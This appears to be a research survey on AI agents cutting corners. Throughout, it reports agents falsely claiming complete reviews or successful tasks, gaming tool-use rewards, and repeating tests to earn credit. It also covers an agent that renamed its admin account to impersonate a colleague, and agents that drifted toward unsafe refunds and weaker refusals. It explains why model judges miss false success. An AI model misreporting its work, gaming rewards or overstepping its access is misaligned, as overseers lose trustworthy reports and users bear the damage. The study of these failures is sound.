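|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents missed defects 1.8 times as often when they falsely claimed a complete review as when they opened every file. They missed even more when they admitted a gap, so the false claim itself can't explain the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. The mix of tasks also affects the miss rates, because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. A false claim does harm after the review because it gives the user no reason to check the work again.

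Even the runs that opened every file were often shallow, and 17.8% of them read less than half of the unique lines. Some agents also read a defect without noticing it. When the team gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs the model restated the step in its correct form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents that take on part of the work. With subagents, the share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Far fewer reviews were incomplete (195 instead of 342 in 600 runs), so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, even though the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The extra reading made the reports more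 trustworthy overall, but presumably used more tokens.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. The team used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. It developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### Claims compared with the actual system state

A support agent can also report a refund that it never issued. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that the task failed.

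Advani first analyzed 9,876 published runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a claim of success and no admission of failure. The share was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani treats the idea that such checking reduces false claims of success as a hypothesis, because telecom may differ in other ways.

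A program sorted the closing messages by phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". This method can count an honest mistake as a false success. For example, an agent might refund the wrong amount, leaving the database wrong, and then truthfully say that it issued a refund.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their messages to tell what they reported. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Of the 1,879 runs that failed these tests and had a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success".

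That percentage covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always write "success" when they finish, so Advani excluded them, along with 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all much older than those in OverclaimBench. The result therefore doesn't show that today's agents report three quarters of their failures as successes.

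### Why model judges accept a confident ending

Many operators use a second language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench with several sets of instructions, and scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64, and giving it the full task specification did not help.

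The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that ended with confident language than to runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Training an agent on such a judge's scores would therefore discourage it from admitting failure. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message does not fully explain the judges' errors.

Judges may also lack the right evidence or be asked the wrong question. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), software that formatted a tool's output misled agents about how much the tool had covered. Two judges assessed each of 46 resulting false answers. The table gives the number of acceptances among the 92 verdicts.

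| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

The judges rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness. Operators rarely have those facts available, and the experiment used selected cases, so a zero error rate is unrealistic in practice.

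Advani's detector is a small statistical classifier that uses the frequency of words and word pairs. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, nearly half of the runs used to test the judge were false successes, compared with about 7% for the detector. Correcting for this difference would raise the judge's figure by only a few points, so the detector would still catch far more.

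Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms. The detector also depended on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. A simpler version recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, but someone has to check the actual outcomes to label them.

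On AppWorld, a detector that used the sequence of the agent's calls scored 0.95, while no judge scored above 0.54. This comparison is of limited use because every run in the test had failed, and the task was to separate runs the agent falsely reported as finished from those it admitted had failed. A judge that correctly called every run unfinished, with equal confidence each time, would score 0.5. An operator could also separate the two groups by reading the status field.

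A newer model with access to the full record can do much better. Yang, He and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a programming report against the session's records. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports and penalises both misses and false alarms. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model scored about 80%. Advani's poorly performing judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and worked on different tasks, so the two results don't conflict.

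### The benefits and costs of a verifier

A verifier is a check that can withhold a result before the company accepts it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added one to agents doing the retail tasks in τ²-bench. After each run, the model that had done the work read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and judged whether the task was complete. It could not look at the database.

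| Task set | Wrong runs rejected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline (pilot) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In retail, wrong results were accepted in 57% of all runs without the verifier and 21% with it, at an extra cost of less than one cent per run. Adding planning, repair and memory to the verifier prevented hardly any more wrong acceptances and made the extra cost about twelve times as high.

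The model call is only a small part of the verifier's cost, because the verifier also withholds correct results. In retail, it withheld 16 correct results and stopped 83 wrong ones. Ignoring the price of the model call, the verifier is worth using if accepting a wrong result loses the company more than about a fifth (16/83) as much as withholding a correct one. In the airline pilot, the threshold is 28%. If a person handles every rejected retail run, the company pays for 99 reviews to find 83 errors. Zhang and colleagues omit the loss from withheld correct results when they estimate the verifier's value, because they still count those results as successes.

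Zhang and colleagues' verifier seems to outperform Advani's judges, though it was given less of each run. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues count a run as a claim of success whenever the conversation ends normally, even if the agent said it couldn't help. Runs with such an admission are easy to reject, so the verifier may catch fewer than 61% of confident false claims.

It also can't undo anything. It acts after the agent has changed the database, so rejecting a mistaken refund doesn't return the money unless a person or another program reverses the payment.

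Checks of the outcome itself are more reliable. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents tried to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after one quick check of its own had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. Tests of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. On the ordinary version of the task, agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

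### Tool calls made for show

An operator who distrusts an agent's reports could count its tool calls or block refund decisions until it has opened the order record, but the agent could still ignore the delivery date in the record and refuse the kettle refund from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls a trained habit of this kind *tool-call hacking*, in which the agent makes valid calls and earns its reward, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return.

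Ma and colleagues studied research agents trained to search the web and other sources. The usual training reward depends only on whether the tool calls have the right format and the final answer is correct. When the team trained an existing design, DeepResearcher, with this reward and a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages found. In another test, the team replaced a tool's results with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. The team describes this as a consistent pattern but gives no rates.

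Their alternative, Proof-of-Use, makes the agent state after each call whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it used. The reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation part is +1 for a step with valid, consistent citations and −1 otherwise.
- The evidence part tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the text. The training program replaces cited passages with irrelevant ones and measures the model's probability of calling the result helpful. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, this part is 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, this part is zero.
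- The answer part mainly measures whether the cited passages support the answer early in training, and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

This reward gives a correct answer at most a third of a point if the agent made no tool calls, and close to a whole point if it made full use of evidence. This removes most of the incentive to answer without calling tools.

The resulting agent spread its calls more evenly, and when it received the word "content", it marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several sources, a model judge accepted 78.0% of its answers, compared with 67.4% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. Proof-of-Use also started from examples written by GPT-5, but a model trained only on those examples reached 41.9%, so the examples alone can't account for the result.

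The evidence part may also teach the agent to trust plausible falsehoods. If the agent calls a result unhelpful, the training program inserts a passage that looks relevant but doesn't have to be true, then rewards the agent for becoming more confident in it.

Rewarding an agent for careful steps can also lead it to take those steps only to earn the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work can instead just run the same test command several times. It deducts points for this repetition.

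### Whether cost pressure is the cause

Tool-call hacking arose without any penalty on tool calls or tokens, and OverclaimBench did not vary a reward. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, since claiming to have finished a long task takes much less effort than finishing it. They leave it to others to test whether this causes overclaiming. They also cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This pressure to appear successful can exist even when nobody is trying to save money.

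Agents also skip work when nothing in the experiment rewards them for economizing. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) asked ten mostly small or older models to write a short summary of the files in a directory. The agents produced output in 86% of runs but read the main records in only 50%, so in at least 36% of runs they produced output without reading those records.

The software that runs the agent is sometimes part of the cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs by commercial models in which no tool had run. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained only the model's guess at the tool's result.

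Rewards without a cost term can also push models in the other direction, toward too many tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models rewarded only for correct answers made more and more tool calls during training, well beyond what the problems required. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a model's reward on tool-use tasks rose steadily while the model became more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool existed, a failure the reward did not measure.

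*ToolSciVer* (2026) trained agents to check scientific claims, with and without a bonus for efficient tool use. The bonus cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and roughly halved response length, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests. The experiment measured whether the verdicts were right, but not whether the agents described their checks truthfully. Nabi and colleagues varied spending caps but likewise measured only whether the repairs worked. To test directly whether cost pressure makes agents misreport their work, researchers could train one model with and without a penalty for tool calls, then compare its reports with its transcripts, as in OverclaimBench.

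## Studies that follow agents and their work over months or many tasks

Nearly all the tests described so far started each task fresh, so nothing the agent left behind in one task could affect the next. If shortcuts leave lasting defects in code, stored notes or shared records, only studies that follow the work over time can show whether the damage grows.

### Open-source projects after adopting Cursor

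Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit several files at once and run tests. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

For comparison, they selected 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same main programming language and had similar patterns of activity beforehand. They used these projects and the adopters' own earlier months to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The difference between that estimate and what happened is the effect of adoption, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

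In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes), but the gain had disappeared after two months. SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code, gave 30% more warnings on average after adoption, and its score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Both of these increases lasted beyond the first months.

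The increase lasted but did not necessarily grow. Part of it came from project size, because Cursor made the projects larger, and a larger project gets more warnings even if its code is no worse. In a second statistical model that accounts for size and the previous month's values, adoption had no clear effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%.

He, Miller and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which complex code slows later work. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39% (their text says 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficient they report). A 42% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, while Cursor nearly tripled output in the same model. They conclude that complexity alone can't explain why the gain vanished, and suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using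 the tool. The cycle would also tend to limit itself, because slower work adds less new code. It would need something more to reinforce itself, such as a team cutting corners because it has fallen behind.

The estimated rise in warnings and complexity also depends on the statistical method. When the team repeated the analysis with two other methods, one gave smaller increases, of 18% for warnings and 26% for complexity. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, gave decreases of 10% and 4%, neither statistically significant. He, Miller and colleagues suggest that these monthly groups were too small to reveal the effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals implied by the published standard errors extend only to increases of about 15% for warnings and 20% for complexity, well below the main estimates.

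### Agents that extend their own code

The Cursor projects can't show whether an agent fails more often when it builds on earlier AI-written code, because people and agents worked on them together and nobody tested the agents. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. An agent first writes a program to meet a short specification. At each later stage it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds two languages and the fifth adds three more. An agent that designs the whole program only for Python saves work at first but has to rewrite much of it later.

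The team measured the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The team calls the other measure structural erosion, but it concerns the code and not the agent's reliability, so *complexity share* is a clearer name here. Each function gets a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through the function. The complexity share is the fraction of the total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10.

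Suppose a program has eight small functions, each with complexity 5 and 25 lines, and one large function with complexity 20 and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 25 each, for a total of 200, and the large one also weighs 200, so the complexity share is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and the share rises to 64%. Writing the feature as a new small function would have lowered the share, but the agent might have had to reorganise the program first.

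Complexity share rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines in the first stage to 240 in the eighth and last.

The share of solutions that passed the core tests also fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, while the average cost of a stage grew 2.2-fold, so the cost per core success roughly quadrupled. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar drop in pass rates, from 80% to 38%, on EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents build on their own code across 98 milestones.

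But later stages may simply be harder, since each new feature has to work with more existing ones. An agent given clean code for the last stage might fail almost as often. SlopCodeBench never replaces the agent's code, because that would remove the effect of the agent's earlier decisions. It therefore can't separate the effect of bad code from the effect of harder tasks.

Human code also deteriorates, but apparently more slowly. Complexity share rose by a median of 0.0053 per sampled commit in 473 open-source Python projects written by humans, and by 0.0264 per stage for agents. These rates are not directly comparable, because a stage adds a whole feature, while two sampled commits may be a day or a year apart. The difference in level is easier to interpret. Complexity share averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 for agents, and only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the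 average agent solution.

Better instructions improved the code's initial quality but mostly didn't slow its decline. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered complexity share by 34–58% and verbosity by 28–36% in three GPT models. The code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved under this prompt. A second prompt, which required a written plan, also improved the code but didn't slow its decline. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by 12% on average. The share of stages that passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points with the list and 3.6 with the plan.

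A company that dropped such a prompt to save the 12% would therefore get somewhat worse code immediately, in addition to a decline that had already begun. If it measured quality only before the change and a year later, it would probably attribute both losses to dropping the prompt.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a business-software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the target to 44.3 at the end of the study, a factor of 2.09. The study's main estimate,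 based on comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

In this study, the gain in speed grew from 1.51-fold three months after a developer adopted AI to 1.99-fold after nine months, whereas in the Cursor projects it disappeared. If AI-written code was making later work harder, newer models and growing experience more than offset this.

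The usual signs of declining quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

Reverts are a poor measure of slow damage because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and can trace it to that change. When a function becomes hard to modify after 20 acceptable changes, there is no single change to undo. Once other code depends on a faulty change, fixing it is usually easier than removing it. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, the model implies 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests.

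Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, but the team couldn't tell whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository. However, two weeks is a short time for the kind of damage seen in SlopCodeBench to appear.

People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If automated review finds fewer faults than people did, the repair rate in the defect equation falls.

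Human review has declined more in some groups than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a human review throughout the period. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Review declined most among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once. In repositories that stayed active throughout, this group's quarterly median was 40%, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

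We can't learn much about the effects of rewarding low costs from either the Cursor projects or the software company. Adopting an AI tool changes who or what writes the code, and a team can use the same tool carefully or hastily. The company didn't limit tokens. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Its target rewarded volume, which can also draw effort away from quality, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but the company was short of reviewers' time, not AI budget. To isolate the effect of rewarding low costs, researchers would have to compare teams that use the same tool under different cost targets.

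### Agents that repeat what earned high ratings

Some agents store records of past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task, so their behaviour can change even though the model stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with such an agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

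The rating measured the customer's satisfaction but none of the shop's loss. For the refund agent described earlier, approving every claim would be the easy method, because the agent wouldn't have to check the order record and customers would rarely complain.

Ten test queries give only a rough rate, since each query changes it by ten percentage points. A larger experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a manually written history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

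| Condition | Cases with a harmful response |
|---|---|
| No stored history | 0% |
| Stored history | 71.8% |
| Stored history, with a note to treat it only as reference | 51.4% |

The figures with stored history are averages across models. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 71.8% figure measures how models respond to such a pattern, not how often one arises in normal use. The simulation shows that such a pattern can arise without anyone planting it, but does not reliably estimate how often this happens.

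Agents can also learn harmful lessons from ordinary work. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on a standard set of software repairs and stored summaries of the strategies it used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work, and 54.4% with the summaries in its instructions. Adding a note about treating memories as reference raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. These before-and-after comparisons can't show whether a fourth round would have lowered it further.

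Agents can also store tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a small program for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then reuse it where the input might be malicious. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In 34.5% of the second tasks, the stored program was unsafe, and in the other 31% the program was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it. A program that skips a check may work for the first job, and nobody may notice the fault until a later one.

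The service agent's collapse was sudden, whereas a model that Shao and colleagues trained on tasks it had generated itself became less safe gradually. But a company with many agents might see a gradual decline even if each agent changes in a single step. Suppose it runs 1,000 service agents with separate memories, and each month 5% of the unaffected ones receive a high rating for an unreasonable refund and change their behaviour. After a year, about 46% would be affected. The abrupt changes would be visible in the records of individual agents. If the company could find the misleading memories, it could delete them to repair the damage.

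### An altered staff directory

Shortcuts can do wider damage when an agent changes a system that other people or agents use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex.

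The agent then sent its question, which was addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results it had received showed the mistake, but it acted on neither. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code downloaded and the account still under the wrong name. The shortcut avoided a search but didn't save effort, because those 81 turns achieved nothing.

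In a real company, the next person or agent to look for Alex Turner could find the renamed account and message the wrong user or grant them access. Restarting the agent from an earlier saved state would not restore the account's name. It can also add to the damage, because the agent may repeat actions it has already taken. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could reissue payments.

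The renamed account is only one case. The same researchers analysed 95 failed runs by other agents, mostly on question answering and programming, but none of those runs changed a shared system, so they can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens. They do show how errors persist within a run. The median error entered 18% of the way through, and failure typically became visible much later. In 72% of runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. When an agent did respond to a problem, it usually changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem. None of the responses fully removed the error.

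Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. Claude, an AI model, made all these judgements using a written protocol, and the researchers do not report how well it agreed with human annotators.

### What the designs can show about growth

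The studies measured change over different periods and in different units.

| Study | How often it measured | Growth it could detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Miller and colleagues | Monthly, before and after adoption | More warnings and complexity across projects | Statistical methods disagree |
| Orlanski and colleagues | After each of three to eight stages | Worse code and more failures in one program | Later stages may be harder |
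| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Monthly for 28 months | More reverts or bug fixes | Slow damage may not cause reverts |
| Shao and colleagues | Every ten rounds for 100 rounds | Gradual or sudden change in one agent | Few test queries |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Throughout each failed run | Spread of an error within a run | No record of effects after the run |

SlopCodeBench provides the clearest evidence that problems grow as work continues. Code quality declined over successive stages in most runs, regardless of the model. Whether the worse code also makes agents less reliable will remain uncertain until someone gives agents clean code at the later stages and compares the results.

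None of these studies varied the incentive to save money. The prompts in SlopCodeBench changed the cost of a stage, but only as a side effect of asking for better code. The agents had a two-hour time limit but no cap on spending or turns, and their code still deteriorated. An operator who sees the same decline after a budget cut therefore can't assume that the cut caused it. Running the same problems with and without a token cap could test this. If the capped agents' code started out worse but declined at the same rate, the cap would have caused a one-off drop in quality, whereas a faster decline would mean that the cap's effect was growing.

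## Company reports and surveys of cost cutting

Many companies changed how they use AI in 2026 to save money. Their reports describe the spending in detail but rarely include measurements of how reliability changed.

By May, agents had pushed up AI bills sharply. A single task can start dozens of agents and use dozens of times as many tokens as a chat message, according to *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Some companies were moving to free open models or small specialised ones. Others split large jobs into steps and gave each step to the cheapest model that could handle it. One consultant put the price per million tokens at $15 for a large model and about five cents for a small one.

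*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI by June. In July, Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month (*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). She said that $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers ($4 million a month in total) is more than any manager has planned for. In the same story, she also said that many companies used Claude Opus, one of the most expensive models, even to write emails. Moving that work to a cheaper model might do no harm.

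In a VentureBeat survey, 21% of companies could not stop a runaway agent's spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). A company that can't do this has to rely on cruder ways to save, such as a cheaper model or a lower default setting.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The most detailed account of such savings comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. In April 2026 the company traced the complaints to three changes and explained them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

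| Change | In force (2026) | Intended benefit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug cleared the reasoning on every turn |
| Limit on the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer output tokens | Results on one evaluation fell by 3% |

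Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Long thinking also used up subscribers' usage limits. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a fair trade-off. After users objected, Anthropic called the change the wrong trade-off and restored the higher default.

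Most users stayed on medium effort, although Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to make the setting easier to find. The company doesn't explain why. Some users were presumably satisfied, and others may have wanted their limits to last longer. But users saw only the medium-effort answers and couldn't compare them with high-effort ones. The fact that most customers keep a cheaper default therefore doesn't show that it works just as well.

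The change to idle sessions was more complicated. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls are available at each turn. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of the conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. That copy is gone after an hour without activity, and the next message is expensive because the model must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token session and uses a significant part of their limit on one message.

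Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, so that the model would have less text to process. Because of the bug, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning from its current turn. It kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

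The bug probably also made these sessions more expensive, because a stored copy helps only when the new request begins with the same text, and the deletions kept changing that text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than they expected.

As an affected session continued, the agent retained less and less information about its earlier decisions. Unlike most of the losses in the evidence, this one grew after the change, but only within a session. A new session would have started with its reasoning intact.

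Anthropic introduced the limit on message length with a new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, the company removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

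The 3% figure comes from the one evaluation that revealed a problem, so the average loss on everyday work may have been smaller. But both models showed the drop, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic also says the limit reduced performance in combination with other changes to the instructions, so the same limit might be harmless in another product.

At least one of the three changes was active on 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20. A chart of average quality would probably have shown a drop in early March, a further drop later that month, a recovery by April 10 and another drop on April 16. Anthropic says the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change affected different users at different times. Users who thought the agent was steadily declining may have experienced several separate drops.

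### Why Anthropic's tests didn't prevent the problems

Anthropic's internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, so InfoQ's conclusion that the tests caught none of the three problems isn't quite right. Anthropic knew about the decline but underestimated how much users would mind.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's employees used the product without noticing the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

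Later, the company had two of its models review the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, but it shows how a company could miss a fault by using a weaker model for reviews or giving the reviewer less of the code.

The tests missed the effect of the length limit because they covered too little. A 3% drop is also easy to mistake for chance unless the test includes a large number of runs. Users' complaints were slow to clarify the problem too, since in early March Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

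Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It will also have more employees use the exact version that customers get. If a change might make the agent less intelligent, the company will introduce it gradually and allow time for problems to appear.

InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Editing before reading enough of the code is a way to do less work, so the audit supports the view that the agent's behaviour changed, not only users' impressions of it. But she analysed past sessions rather than running an experiment, and the tasks may also have changed.

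A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in place after April 20, and that a script to counteract them improved the agent's work. InfoQ takes the improvement as confirmation that the length limit had lowered quality, but the script was designed to counter five kinds of failure, and the improvement could have come from countering any of them.

### Was Anthropic trying to save money?

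Anthropic gives reducing delay as a main reason for both lowering the effort and clearing old reasoning. A Hacker News commenter suspected that this was an excuse and that the company wanted to cut its own costs for idle sessions. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, because processing fewer tokens reduces both delay and cost. When subscribers pay a flat fee, the provider keeps part of that saving, as in Mahmood's routing game. Anthropic also told Fortune that the whole industry is short of computing power.

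Whatever their motive, employees changed the settings and instructions around Claude, not the model itself, so Claude did not learn from rewards to work less carefully. One of the three problems was a programming error. The case is evidence that efficiency measures can lower quality and that a large developer can overlook the damage, but not that agents learn to cut corners when operators reward low costs.

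The company reversed all three changes within five weeks of making them, largely because its users complained. Complaints are less likely when nobody is watching the agent. According to InfoQ, Reddit users found that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs show it. One user pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but may not appear in an automated process until three tasks later.

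### Routers in commercial use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of a day soon after the launch, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. The failure is little evidence of how the router performs when it works as intended.

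According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the signals used to train the router include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. Of these, only the measure of correctness can reveal a wrong answer that the user believes. Mahmood's game leaves out this kind of failure.

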